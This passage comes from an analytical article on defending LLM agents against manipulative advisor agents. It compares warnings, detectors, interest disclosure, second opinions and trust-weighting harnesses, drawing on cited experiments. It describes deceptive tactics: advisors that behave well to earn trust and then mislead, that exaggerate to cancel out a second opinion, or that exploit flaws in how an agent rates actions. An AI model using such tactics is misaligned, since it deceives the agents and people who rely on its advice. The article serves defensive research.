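Requiring more trials before the flag clears would make this harder, but it would also cause more alerts when the advice is good. Slow steering may be easier to detect across many tasks. An unadvised agent that tried each service once and then kept the better one, breaking ties at random, would settle on B in 45% of runs. If agents with a particular advisor nearly always settled on B, the pattern would be noticeable even if no single run had raised an alert.

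## How would a counter-advisory signal work?

A counter-advisory signal can be a standing warning that advice may be manipulative, a warning that appears only when a detector finds something suspicious, a disclosure of what the advisor stands to gain, or an opposing recommendation from a second agent. When Robinson and colleagues gave AI agents a standing warning, the share of problems the agents solved rose by 18.1 percentage points under malicious advice but fell by 15.6 points under honest advice. The other forms could do better because their content can depend on whether the advice is good, but most of the evidence for them comes from studies of people or of other kinds of attack.

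### A standing warning

The researchers added the warning to the instructions each of the six decision agents received before a task. They told the agents that the recommendation "can either be helpful or manipulative" and to follow it only if they believed it was correct. The wording was the same whether the advisor was honest or malicious.

The table shows how the warning changed the solve rates, in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the reported averages.

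| Task | Change under malicious advice | Change under honest advice | Harm recovered | Benefit retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | +25.0 | −20.8 | 50% | Below zero |
| Online commerce | +28.3 | −20.0 | 61% | 16% |
| Code merging | +0.8 | −5.8 | 3% | 82% |
| Average | +18.1 | −15.6 | 45% | 22% |

The paper's main text swaps the web and commerce figures for malicious advice, so the table follows its detailed results.

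In web navigation and commerce, the warning recovered at least half of the loss from malicious advice but removed nearly all the benefit of honest advice. With an honest advisor and a warning, the web agents solved 62.5% of the problems, fewer than the 79.2% they solved alone. The web task had only four problems, and neither change in it was statistically significant.

With the warning, Qwen3.8-27B gained the most under malicious advice (35.0 points) and lost the most under honest advice (31.7 points). DeepSeek V4 Flash benefited more overall, gaining 28.3 points and losing 11.7. Grok 4.5 gained nothing under malicious advice and lost 13.3 points under honest advice. Overall, the warning seems to have made agents less willing to follow any advice.

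On these averages, adding the warning is never the best policy. Taking all advice and ignoring all advice work equally well when a third of advisors are malicious. Even then, agents would solve about 71% of problems under either policy but only about 67% with the warning.

In code merging, the small gain under malicious advice was not statistically significant. The agents could not run the code, and they rated the malicious advisor's choices at −0.32 on average, less negatively than in the other two tasks. In one published example, the malicious advisor found a technical fault with each of the four code changes, including the correct one. A general warning doesn't help an agent that already suspects manipulation work out which of these objections is real.

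Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms*, tested a general security warning against a different kind of attack. They built four simulated systems in which AI agents plan trips, write financial articles, write software or debate a question. One agent in each system was hostile and tried to talk the others into one of 188 harmful actions, such as asking a customer for credit card details. Unlike a pure advisor, the hostile agent also had its own job, but it could cause the harmful action only by persuading another agent.

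Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of attempts with Llama-3.1-70B and 41.5% with GPT-4.1. Adding the warning to every agent's instructions lowered the success rate by 3.6% for Llama but raised it by 3.3% for GPT-4.1 and 22.1% for Mistral-Nemo, relative to each model's rate without the warning. The paper's text instead gives reductions of 6.9% for Llama and 3.3% for GPT-4.1, but by either set of figures the warning barely helped these models, all of which are now old.

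### A warning triggered by a detector

Nöther and colleagues had more success with a guardian, an extra agent that read the messages between the others and ended the run if it judged that any of them was behaving adversarially. The guardian cut the attack's success rate by 59% for Mistral-Nemo, 55% for Llama, 28% for Command-R and 24% for GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1, about 31% of attacks still succeeded.

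Ending a run prevents the harmful action but also leaves the task undone, so these reductions cannot be compared with the recovered solve rates in the advice experiment. The guardian had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so most of its alerts would be false if hostile agents were rare, as with a premature-commitment flag.

A detector may also do much worse on manipulation it has not seen before. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied hidden intentions, which they define as covert aims in a model's answers that can steer what users believe or do. Their ten categories include undisclosed product promotion, unjustified claims of expertise and invented social consensus. For each category, they generated 400 questions and collected answers from small language models, half of which contained the hidden intention. They triggered each intention with two different topics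 or contexts, so that they could test a detector on one it had not learned from.

Conventional classifiers did badly when the context changed. For several categories, their F1 score fell below 0.15 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases caught. A detector that had learned to spot biased advice about cloud services might therefore miss the same tactics in advice about used cars. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that merely shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

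LLM judges did not solve the problem, even when the researchers used more capable models and models trained to reason. The test should have been easier than real use, because the hidden intentions showed openly in a single reply. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that unless false alarms are extremely rare, a detector will either overwhelm the people who check its alerts or miss rare but serious manipulation.

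Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, set aside the problem of detecting manipulation and tested whether accurate warnings could help people. In their experiment, 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen, and the chatbot tried to steer them towards a harmful conclusion without revealing its aim. For instance, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

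About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a label appeared under each manipulative reply. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. The warnings also lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. They had a smaller effect on whether participants planned to act on the advice.

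The labels were accurate because the researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. They had first tried an LLM classifier on 100 replies, but it agreed with two human annotators little more than chance would predict (κ = 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even the annotators agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.35 to 0.49).

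A real adversary would not reveal its plan, so the experiment shows what a nearly perfect detector might achieve with people. No participant spoke to an honest chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much good advice people would have rejected after a false alarm.

An imperfect detector could still help an AI agent if hostile advisors were common enough. Suppose that it catches 80% of malicious advisors and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and that the program running the agent hides the advice after an alert. These are the solve rates it would produce, based on the averages from Robinson and colleagues:

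| Policy | 5% of advisors malicious | 20% of advisors malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Take all advice, no warning | 88.1% | 79.0% |
| Take all advice, standing warning | 74.2% | 70.1% |
| Ignore all advice | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Hide advice when the detector fires | 87.8% | 83.9% |

When 20% of advisors are malicious, the detector raises the solve rate by about five points compared with taking all advice. When 5% are malicious, it slightly lowers the solve rate because most alerts are false. In both cases it does far better than the standing warning, since most honest advice reaches the agent without a warning.

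### Disclosing the advisor's interest

With disclosure, the agent, or the person relying on it, learns that the advisor benefits from some of the available choices. This requires no judgement about individual messages. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested disclosure in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* with people who had to choose between two index funds.

Both funds tracked the same invented index, but their fees differed. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. Someone investing 100 units at a time was left with 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units' worth of the index in A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in B, so B was better whatever the market did. A was better for anyone investing 66 units or less at a time.

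The researchers instructed a chatbot to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Some participants saw it as a neutral AI advisor. Others learned that their bank provided it, and that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. The table shows how many participants chose the better fund:

| Advice | Chatbot promotes the better fund | Chatbot promotes the worse fund |
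|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot was highly persuasive in both directions, and the disclosure made no significant difference. People who were good at the task were also vulnerable. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund.

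The disclosure left out the most useful fact, namely which choice would trigger the bonus. Participants had a reason to be suspicious but could not tell whether the bank would profit from the fund its chatbot recommended or from the other one.

More specific disclosure may not be enough for people either. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues in which explicitly disclosing sponsorship did not significantly reduce a chatbot's success in promoting sponsored products. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure sometimes backfired, for instance because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

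AI agents don't obviously feel this social pressure, but they may have trouble using the information. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which LLMs accounted for a speaker's incentives in controlled tests but did so less well with realistic material such as online advertisements.

If an agent could use the information properly, it would gain most from knowing which option the advisor profits from. Suppose the advisor earns a commission whenever the agent uses service B. If the advisor would recommend B whether or not B was better, its recommendation is no evidence for B, and the agent should decide as if it had received no advice. A recommendation of A from the same advisor would be good evidence for A, because it goes against the advisor's interest.

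This reasoning works only if the disclosure is true. A hostile advisor could claim to profit from A so that its recommendation of B would look sincere. The agent therefore needs to learn about the advisor's interest from another source, such as a contract or the company that operates the advisor.

### An opposing recommendation

A second agent can offer evidence about the options themselves. Greubel and colleagues asked their chatbot's underlying model to find the better fund instead of telling it which one to promote, and it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases. The same model could have given a correct second opinion to the participants whom the chatbot misled.

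How much a second agent helps depends on whether it forms its own view. Suppose that a hostile or an honest advisor recommends one of the two services, A or B, and that a second agent makes its own recommendation before the first of the 50 jobs. One kind of second agent always opposes the advisor. Another does not see the advisor's message and picks the better service 70% of the time. When the decision agent tests the services, it follows the ten-trial rule, with the first advisor breaking ties. The table shows the expected number of successes lost:

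| Second agent and response | Hostile first advisor | Honest first advisor |
|---|---|---|
| No second agent; obey the advisor | 5.0 | 0 |
| Always opposes; test both services | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Forms its own view; test only if the two disagree | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Forms its own view; always follow it | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A second agent that always opposes the advisor triggers a test every time. The losses are the same as with an exploration minimum alone, so the agent's recommendation adds nothing. An independent second agent triggers a test in 70% of cases when the advisor is hostile but only 30% when the advisor is honest.

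An unadvised agent would lose about 2.3 successes. Compared with that baseline, testing only after a disagreement prevents about 71% of the harm from hostile advice and keeps about 77% of the benefit of honest advice. Always following the second agent does better against a hostile first advisor, but it gives up about two-thirds of the benefit of an honest one and leaves the decision agent unprotected if the second agent is the hostile one.

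These figures assume that the two agents' errors are unrelated. If both used the same model, or if the second read the advisor's message before forming its view, they would probably agree on the wrong service more often. Ko and colleagues' experiment is consistent with honest opinions helping, since GPT-4o withstood one or two hostile peers when the rest of the five were honest.

Research on human groups also favours real disagreement over assigned opposition. In a 2001 experiment by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, a person who sincerely disagreed with a group did more to stimulate good solutions than any of three versions of a devil's advocate (someone assigned to argue the other side). Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and reported in 2002 that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information.

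An AI agent told to argue against every recommendation is a devil's advocate in this sense. It poses a further risk because, when the first advisor is honest, the second agent has to argue against the best option, which is what Robinson and colleagues told their malicious advisor to do.

Conflicting advice can also confuse the agent that receives it. This was the most common kind of failure in *CONSCIENTIA*, a study of LLM agents under the influence of other agents. The researchers classed the agent as susceptible in 93.5% of the 525 episodes in this category. They did this analysis after the experiment, so it cannot show that the conflict caused the failures, but it is still a reason to give the agent a set procedure for disagreements, such as testing both services, instead of leaving it to weigh two persuasive messages.

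### When the advisor expects a second opinion

An advisor that expects the agent to seek a second opinion can shift its own recommendation to offset it, a response modelled in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose that the agent must decide how many of its 50 jobs to give to service B, and that it takes the average of two recommendations. The hostile advisor wants B to get 40 jobs. If it expects the second agent to recommend 30, it can recommend 50:

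(50 + 30) / 2 = 40.

The agent ends up exactly where the advisor wanted, as if it had never asked for a second opinion.

The advisor can do this only while it has room to exaggerate. If the second agent recommended giving B just 10 jobs, the advisor would have to recommend 70 to reach its target, but there are only 50 jobs. If it recommends all 50, B gets 30 jobs instead of 40, and the expected loss falls from 4.0 successes to 3.0. The tactic is also less reliable when the advisor cannot predict the second opinion. If the agent has to choose one service for a single job, the advisor has no number to inflate, but it can still make its case more forcefully.

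An honest advisor might also exaggerate if it expected a poor second opinion, so an extreme recommendation doesn't prove that the advisor is hostile. The agent could reduce the problem by collecting both recommendations before either advisor sees the other's. Instead of averaging them, it could also test both services when the recommendations differ widely, so exaggerating would make a test more likely.

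### Which signals add information

A signal adds information if it would change with the advisor or the options. The standing warning was the same for honest and malicious advisors, so it could only add doubt. The bank's disclosure had the same weakness because it was identical whichever fund would earn the bonus. A devil's advocate's recommendation depends entirely on the first advisor's, so it provides no independent evidence about the options. The devil's advocate's arguments may still point the agent towards facts the agent can check.

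A reliable detector would add information about the advice, but the experiments with hidden intentions and DISARM suggest that none exists yet. Disclosing which option the advisor profits from would help the agent interpret each recommendation. An independent second opinion can add evidence about which option is better, which the agent still needs after deciding not to trust the advisor.

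## Can an agent learn how far to trust its advisor?

An agent can estimate how reliable its advisor is and give the advice more or less weight as the evidence changes. When Robinson and colleagues wrapped their six agents in a program that did this, it undid about 90% of the harm from malicious advice but kept only about 14% of the benefit of honest advice. Methods that check some answers against the truth did better in other tests, but an advisor that behaves well until the agent trusts it can defeat some of them.

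Trust-weighting is the main alternative to the three safeguards. It adjusts each advisor's influence according to what the advisor recommends or how its past advice turned out, as EXP4 does in bandit problems. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) also let the agent choose when to ask for a suggestion, so that it can weigh the value of advice against the penalty for asking.

### How the vigilance harness works

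The agents in the malicious-advice experiment often took actions that they would have rated as harmful if asked. The vigilance harness, the program that Robinson and colleagues built, asks for the rating every time and uses it. For each decision, it sends three queries to a language model, each in a separate context:

- The extraction query reads the advice and names the action it recommends, which must be one of the available actions.
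- The value query rates that action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (the best possible step), without seeing the advice.
- The unadvised query chooses an action for the task, without seeing the advice or the rating.

Only the extraction query includes the advisor's arguments. In the Camaro example, the agent would rate the half-price listing with a value query that leaves out the promise of $40,000 in savings.

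The harness then updates its trust in the advisor, λ, which lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. It converts the rating v into a likelihood that the advisor is honest,

L = (1 + v) / 2,

and combines this with the current trust by Bayes' rule:

P = Lλ / (Lλ + (1 − L)(1 − λ)).

Trust then moves part of the way towards P:

New λ = λ + α|v|(P − λ).

The step size α was 0.5 in the experiments. Because the formula also multiplies by |v|, a rating near zero barely changes trust.

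Finally, each available action gets the score

Score = τ × (1 if it is the unadvised choice, otherwise 0) + λ × (1 if it is the advised action, otherwise 0),

where τ is the agent's own skill, estimated from how often it solves such problems alone. When the advised action and the unadvised choice differ, the agent follows the advice only if λ is greater than τ. This makes sense if λ is the probability that the advised action is right, because the agent then picks the action more likely to be right.

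Suppose the agent's own skill is 0.7 and the advisor recommends an action that the value query rates at −0.5. Then L and P are both 0.25, and trust falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.44, so the agent keeps its own choice. If the rating were +0.8, P would be 0.9 and trust would rise to 0.66. That is still below 0.7, so the agent would ignore this good advice. A second recommendation with the same rating would raise trust to 0.77, and the agent would follow it.

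A single positive rating v raises trust from 0.5 to 0.5 + v²/4, which is only 0.75 even for a perfect rating. An agent with a skill of 0.7 follows an advisor's first recommendation over its own choice only if the rating is above about 0.89.

This limit matters because each commerce and code-merging problem involved just one decision. The paper doesn't state whether trust carried over between problems, but the results suggest it reset to 0.5 each time. In one test, the researchers set the agents' skill to 0.8 instead of estimating it. With honest advice, the agents solved 68.3% of the code-merging problems, about the same as the 66.7% they solved alone. If trust had carried over, the honest code recommendations, with an average rating of about +0.92, would have pushed it above 0.8 by the second problem. The agents would then have followed most of the good advice and solved many more problems.

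### What the harness gained and lost

Robinson and colleagues report the solve rates below, with each agent's skill fixed at its estimated value. The last two columns are calculated from their averages.

| Task | Malicious advice with harness | Honest advice with harness | Harm recovered | Benefit retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 70.8% | 66.7% | 83% | Below zero |
| Online commerce | 66.7% | 71.7% | 98% | 16% |
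| Code merging | 63.3% | 83.3% | 87% | 53% |
| Average | 66.9% | 73.9% | 90% | 14% |

Under malicious advice, the harness raised the average solve rate by 36.4 percentage points, twice as much as the standing warning did. It helped all six models, including Grok 4.5, which gained 30 points with the harness but none with the warning. Under honest advice, the harness lowered the solve rate by 17.2 points, slightly more than the warning did.

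The paper's abstract claims that the harness recovers baseline performance "while retaining the benefit of positive influence". The figures support the first part much better than the second. With the harness and an honest advisor, the agents' average solve rate was only 2.7 percentage points higher than when they worked alone, and in web navigation it was lower.

The update rule explains much of this loss. In commerce, honest recommendations were rated about +0.65 on average, which raises trust only to about 0.60. The agents' skill there averaged 0.68, so they would usually have ignored honest advice that differed from their own choice. Honest code recommendations had higher ratings, and the agents kept more of the benefit.

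Robinson and colleagues acknowledge the loss and attribute it to the agents' high skill, which leaves them less to gain from good advice than to lose from bad advice. But that is also a reason to ignore advice altogether. On these averages, the harness beats both ignoring all advice and taking all of it only if between about 32% and 39% of advisors are malicious, and then by less than half a percentage point.

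Fixing the skill value at 0.5 worked much better on two of the tasks. On one-decision problems, this setting makes the harness take the advice if the recommended action has a positive rating. Under honest advice, the agents then solved every code-merging problem and 93.3% of the commerce problems, so they kept the full benefit. Under malicious advice, they solved 55.0% of the code-merging problems and 58.3% of the commerce problems, which undid 55% and 79% of the harm. Across these two tasks, the rule beat ignoring advice unless more than about 74% of advisors were malicious, and it beat taking all advice whatever the share.

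Web navigation is the exception. With the skill value at 0.5 and honest advice, the agents solved only 33.3% of the problems, far fewer than they solved alone. Even honest links had received average ratings close to zero, so trust may have risen and fallen along the route, and the agents may have kept switching between the advisor's route and their own. The paper concludes that the harness works best when the skill value matches the agent's real skill, but the overall average supports this only because of the four web problems. The simple rule needs a new test, because the other two tasks had only 20 problems in total and the rule was identified only after the results were known.

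Setting the skill value too low, at 0.2, cut the share of problems the agents solved under malicious advice to 1.4%, from 30.6% without the harness. A single bad rating can lower trust only to 0.25, which is still above 0.2, so the agents followed the advisor every time on one-decision problems.

The harness also depends on accurate ratings. In the supplementary Sokoban puzzles, the models rated harmful moves less negatively than harmful actions in the other tasks, and the standing warning protected the models better than the harness did. Because the value query omits the advisor's reasons, its ratings cannot reflect a fact that an honest advisor points out and the agent has missed.

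### Capping the effect of advice

The harness either follows a recommendation or ignores it. An agent could instead listen to every recommendation but limit how far any of them can change its mind. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, worked out the best limit in a mathematical model. The adviser reports its beliefs truthfully with a known probability p, and otherwise may send any message at all. The agent has some information of its own and chooses the rule that maximises

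p × (expected payoff if the adviser is honest) + (1 − p) × (lowest expected payoff a misaligned adviser could cause).

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to using a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that the agent accepts unchanged. If a report falls outside the region, the agent replaces it with the closest belief on the boundary, with distance measured in a way that reflects the stakes. It then combines that belief with its own evidence by Bayes' rule.

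Suppose an adviser reports the probability that service A is better than service B, and the trust region runs from 30% to 70%. A hostile adviser reports 5%. The results of the agent's own trials are three times as likely if A is better than if B is better. If the agent took the report at face value, the odds in favour of A would be (0.05 / 0.95) × 3 = 0.16, or a probability of 14%, and it would choose B. If it treats the report as 30%, the odds are (0.30 / 0.70) × 3 = 1.29, or 56%, and it correctly chooses A. The cap limits the hostile adviser's influence without removing it, so the agent's own evidence can outweigh the report.

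A more trustworthy adviser earns a wider region. In one simple case, A and B are equally likely to be better, the adviser knows which one is, and the agent has no evidence of its own. The agent states a probability and pays a penalty equal to the square of its error. If it caps reports at q and 1 − q, its expected penalty in the worst case is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. With an adviser that is honest 80% of the time, the region therefore runs from 20% to 80%. At 50%, it shrinks to a single point and the agent ignores the adviser. Dworczak and Smolin show that whenever there are only two possibilities, the agent should ignore an adviser that is honest less than half the time.

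If the agent has only two possible actions, such as accepting or rejecting an application, and no information of its own, the best rule is generally either to take all reports at face value or to ignore them all.

With more possibilities, even a mostly dishonest adviser can be useful. Suppose one of four cars is the best deal, the agent has no idea which, and an honest adviser would name it. If the adviser is honest 30% of the time, an agent that always buys the named car is right at least 30% of the time, whatever the adviser does otherwise, compared with 25% for a random guess. In some problems with N possible states, advice becomes valuable once the adviser is honest more than 1/N of the time.

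These results are theorems, and Dworczak and Smolin didn't test them on LLM agents. Many LLM advisors give reasons and recommendations instead of probabilities, so a developer would have to turn their messages into reported beliefs. The harder problem is that the agent must already know how likely the advisor is to be honest.

### Learning from checked answers

One way to estimate an advisor's reliability is to check some of its answers. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, keep a record of which answers turned out to be correct, both for six advisors and for the agent working alone. The estimates depend on the question, so an advisor can be reliable in science and unreliable in logic. The method makes the agent's model pay less attention to text from less reliable advisors. It also estimates how accurate the agent would be with advice:

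Accuracy with advice = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ).

Here T is the estimated reliability of the best available advisor, ρ is the agent's accuracy with trustworthy advice, κ is its accuracy alone, and δ is how far unreliable advice lowers its accuracy below κ. The agent uses the advice only if its estimated accuracy with the advice is at least κ. With the average solve rates that Robinson and colleagues measured, κ is 71.2%, ρ is 91.1% and δ is 40.6 points, so the agent should take advice only if T is at least about 67%.

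To test the method, Feng and colleagues replaced a share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on the harder of two sets of questions:

| Share of answers replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy with ordinary advice | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
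| Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem used advice | 90% | 83% | 76% | 61% | 21% |

With BaRe-Mem, the agent did better than it did alone at every level of misleading advice, and better than with ordinary advice even when the researchers replaced none of the advice. The agent needed the option to work alone. When the researchers removed that option and kept only the weighting of advisors, accuracy eventually fell below what the agent achieved without advice because, as with EXP4, the best of several bad advisors can still do harm.

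This is better evidence than the harness results that an agent can keep the benefit of advice, but the adversary was easier to handle. The researchers set the share of wrong answers, and no advisor chose when to lie or tried to protect its reputation. The method also reads and changes the model's internal computations, so developers can't use it on a model they can access only through a company's ordinary interface.

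An advisor with a good average record may still lie in some situations. It might give sound advice on routine purchases and lie only about expensive ones. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) presents CESA-LinUCB, an algorithm that learns in which situations to trust each source. The sources score the agent's actions afterwards, so they are more like judges than advisors, but a hostile judge can also teach the agent to choose badly.

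In each round, the algorithm estimates how trustworthy each source is in the current situation x:

Trust in source m = 1 / (1 + exp(−θₘᵀx)),

where θₘ contains the weights it has learned for that source. It chooses an action using LinUCB, the rule that MACE also uses, and gives more weight to the scores from trusted sources when it updates its reward estimates. In a small random share of rounds, it also finds out whether the action was really good. It then raises its trust in the sources that scored the action correctly and lowers its trust in the others, for situations like that one.

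Ghasemi and Crowley simulated a choice among five actions with ten sources, 80% of which they class as adversarial. Two sources were honest. Three told the truth in half of the possible situations and reversed their scores in the other half. The other five praised every action. CESA-LinUCB's total regret levelled off at about 100, while an agent that relied on the median score accumulated more than 1,900. Checking about 5% of rounds worked almost as well as checking all of them, but the method performed poorly when fewer than 1% were checked.

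The hostile majority was weaker than its 80% share suggests, because five of the hostile sources gave every action the same high score. In a simple average, those five would have no effect on which action looked best, so the algorithm mainly had to separate two honest sources from three that lied some of the time. An agent using the median had a harder problem, because half of the scores it saw carried no information.

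The checks also need a long task. One test ran for 5,000 rounds, so a 5% rate gives about 250 checks. In a 50-job task, the same rate would give two or three, far too few to learn when each source lies. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. As with MACE, though, the proof doesn't cover a source that changes its behaviour partway through.

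### Adjusting trust within a group

A third way to use checked answers is to tell the agents directly how much to trust one another. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested this in groups of agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one member insisting on a wrong answer throughout. That member was an equal in the discussion, but like an advisor, it could affect the others only through its messages.

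The defence is based on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group. In each round, an agent's belief becomes

New belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ)r × current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − r) × weighted average of peers' beliefs,

where γ is its attachment to its initial belief and r is its resistance to its peers. Suppose that γ is 0.2 and r is 0.5, and that an agent and its honest peers all give the attacker's answer a 10% chance. The attacker is certain of it. If the attacker has half the weight in the average, the agent's belief in the wrong answer rises to 28% after one round. If it has a tenth of the weight, the belief rises only to 14%.

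Abedini and colleagues fitted this formula to the beliefs the agents reported; the agents did not calculate it themselves. It accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the questions. The formula also implies that if the other agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually wins them all over. Making every agent more stubborn would help, but would also make them slower to accept a good argument. The researchers therefore tried to reduce only the weight the agents gave to the attacker.

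In this defence, the operator uses questions with known answers to grade each agent's first answer, before any discussion. The operator then attaches a trust score to each agent's messages and instructs the others to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority. The warm-up version asks ten questions before the main task and sets trust to the square of each agent's accuracy, so an agent that is right 80% of the time gets a score of 0.64. These scores never change. The random-check version starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the scores on a random 20% of questions during the task.

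A more patient attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and became hostile afterwards. The table shows how often the attack turned an honest agent's correct first answer into a wrong final one, on questions that the group got right without an attacker:

| Agents' model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, patient attacker | Warm-up and random checks, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
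| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against an attacker that was hostile from the start, the warm-up reduced the damage for every model, and random checks reduced it for every model except MiniMax. Against the patient attacker, the warm-up was far worse than no defence, because the attacker received a high trust score and the other agents were told to rely on it. Adding a defence changed GPT-OSS-120B from the hardest model to mislead to the easiest.

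Adding random checks after the warm-up undid much of this damage. But three of the five models still did worse against the patient attacker with the combined defence than against the ordinary attacker with no defence. The patient attacker knew exactly when the warm-up took place, which Abedini and colleagues describe as a worst case. They do not report results for random checks alone against this attacker, although that version has no warm-up to exploit.

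Their grading method may have another weakness. It scores only an agent's first answer, so an attacker could answer correctly, keep its high score, and then argue for a wrong answer during the discussion. Grading the advice each agent gives the others would fix this.

### Advisors that earn trust before they misuse it

Any method that rewards good behaviour with influence gives a hostile advisor a reason to behave well for a while. *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State* (2020) presents a theoretical model in which a sender whom nobody believes may benefit from telling the truth in early rounds. The AI assistant that Musaffar and colleagues tested on student teams followed a similar pattern.

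The vigilance harness has the same weakness whenever trust carries over from one decision to the next. Suppose again that the agent's skill is 0.7 and the step size is 0.5. Five good recommendations, each rated +0.8, raise trust from 0.5 to 0.94. If the advisor then starts recommending actions rated −0.5, trust falls to 0.91 after the first, 0.88 after the second and 0.72 after the fifth. The agent follows all five, although the harness has rated each one as harmful. It would follow the first bad recommendation even if that were rated −0.9, because trust would still be 0.71, just above the agent's skill.

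Restarting trust for every problem prevents this, but it also makes the agent ignore much good advice from an advisor it has no record of. A developer could instead let trust build up but block any recommended action that the agent itself rates negatively, so that even an advisor with an excellent record could not persuade it to take an action it considers harmful. Robinson and colleagues did not test this combination.

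The block would fail if the ratings were wrong, and a hostile advisor could exploit this by recommending the harmful option that the agent is most likely to overrate, such as a code change with a subtle flaw. In the experiments, the advisor received no information about the harness and no instructions to exploit its ratings, so the 90% of harm recovered may overstate how well the harness would do against an advisor that knew how it worked. Using a different model for the value query might help, since the agent's own model may make the same mistake in its rating as in its choice.

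Reputation also protects the agent least when the advisor no longer needs a good one. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that reports its confidence to a user, who decides whether to delegate a task to it. In the model's final round, no equilibrium exists in which the agent reports honestly. A hostile advisor might likewise give up its reputation for one sufficiently valuable lie, even if it could have kept advising for years. A long record of good advice on small purchases is therefore weak evidence about what the advisor will recommend when a large payment is at stake.

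Some advisors may be able to gain trust without a track record. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an advisor can gain influence by investing in signs of credibility, such as a certificate, without changing its recommendation. If an agent based its initial trust on such signs, a hostile advisor could start with influence it would otherwise have to earn.

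## What evidence would show that a safeguard protects decisions?

A safeguard protects decisions if it prevents most of the loss from hostile advice, keeps most of the gain from honest advice, and still does both when the advisor knows how it works. To show this, a study would need to test the safeguard with several kinds of advice on several hundred different tasks. Robinson and colleagues tested two defences, the vigilance harness and the standing warning, under honest and hostile advice, but on only 24 problems.

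### The conditions an experiment needs

Each of the three safeguards can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The decision agent should attempt the same tasks with every combination under each of four kinds of advice, making 32 conditions.

| Advice | What it measures |
|---|---|
| None | The unadvised baseline, and whether the safeguard changes the agent's work without an advisor |
| Honest | How much of the benefit of advice remains |
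| Hostile | How much harm the safeguard prevents |
| Mixed | Whether the agent copes when it doesn't know which advisors are hostile |

Without the first condition, a general improvement can look like protection. ECLoop, a program that makes coding agents examine evidence before they edit, raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 56.2% to 68.0% with no advisor involved. If hostile advice lowered the model's success rate by 20 percentage points both with and without ECLoop, adding ECLoop would raise the rate under hostile advice from 36.2% to 48.0%, even though the advisor would do as much damage as before.

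An attack can also distort the comparison. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools that websites supply, reports that an attack may lower task completion by distracting the agent, or raise it because a malicious tool with a fitting name can lead the agent through more of the task. The paper therefore measures a defence's effect on usefulness only against a baseline with no attack.

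A test of a safeguard needs to include honest advice, because a safeguard can block manipulation by making the agent impossible to persuade. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), training models only to resist persuasion made them better at keeping right answers but much worse at giving up wrong ones. A test with only hostile persuasion would have missed the second effect. Training models both to resist hostile persuasion and to accept helpful persuasion gave the best overall accuracy.

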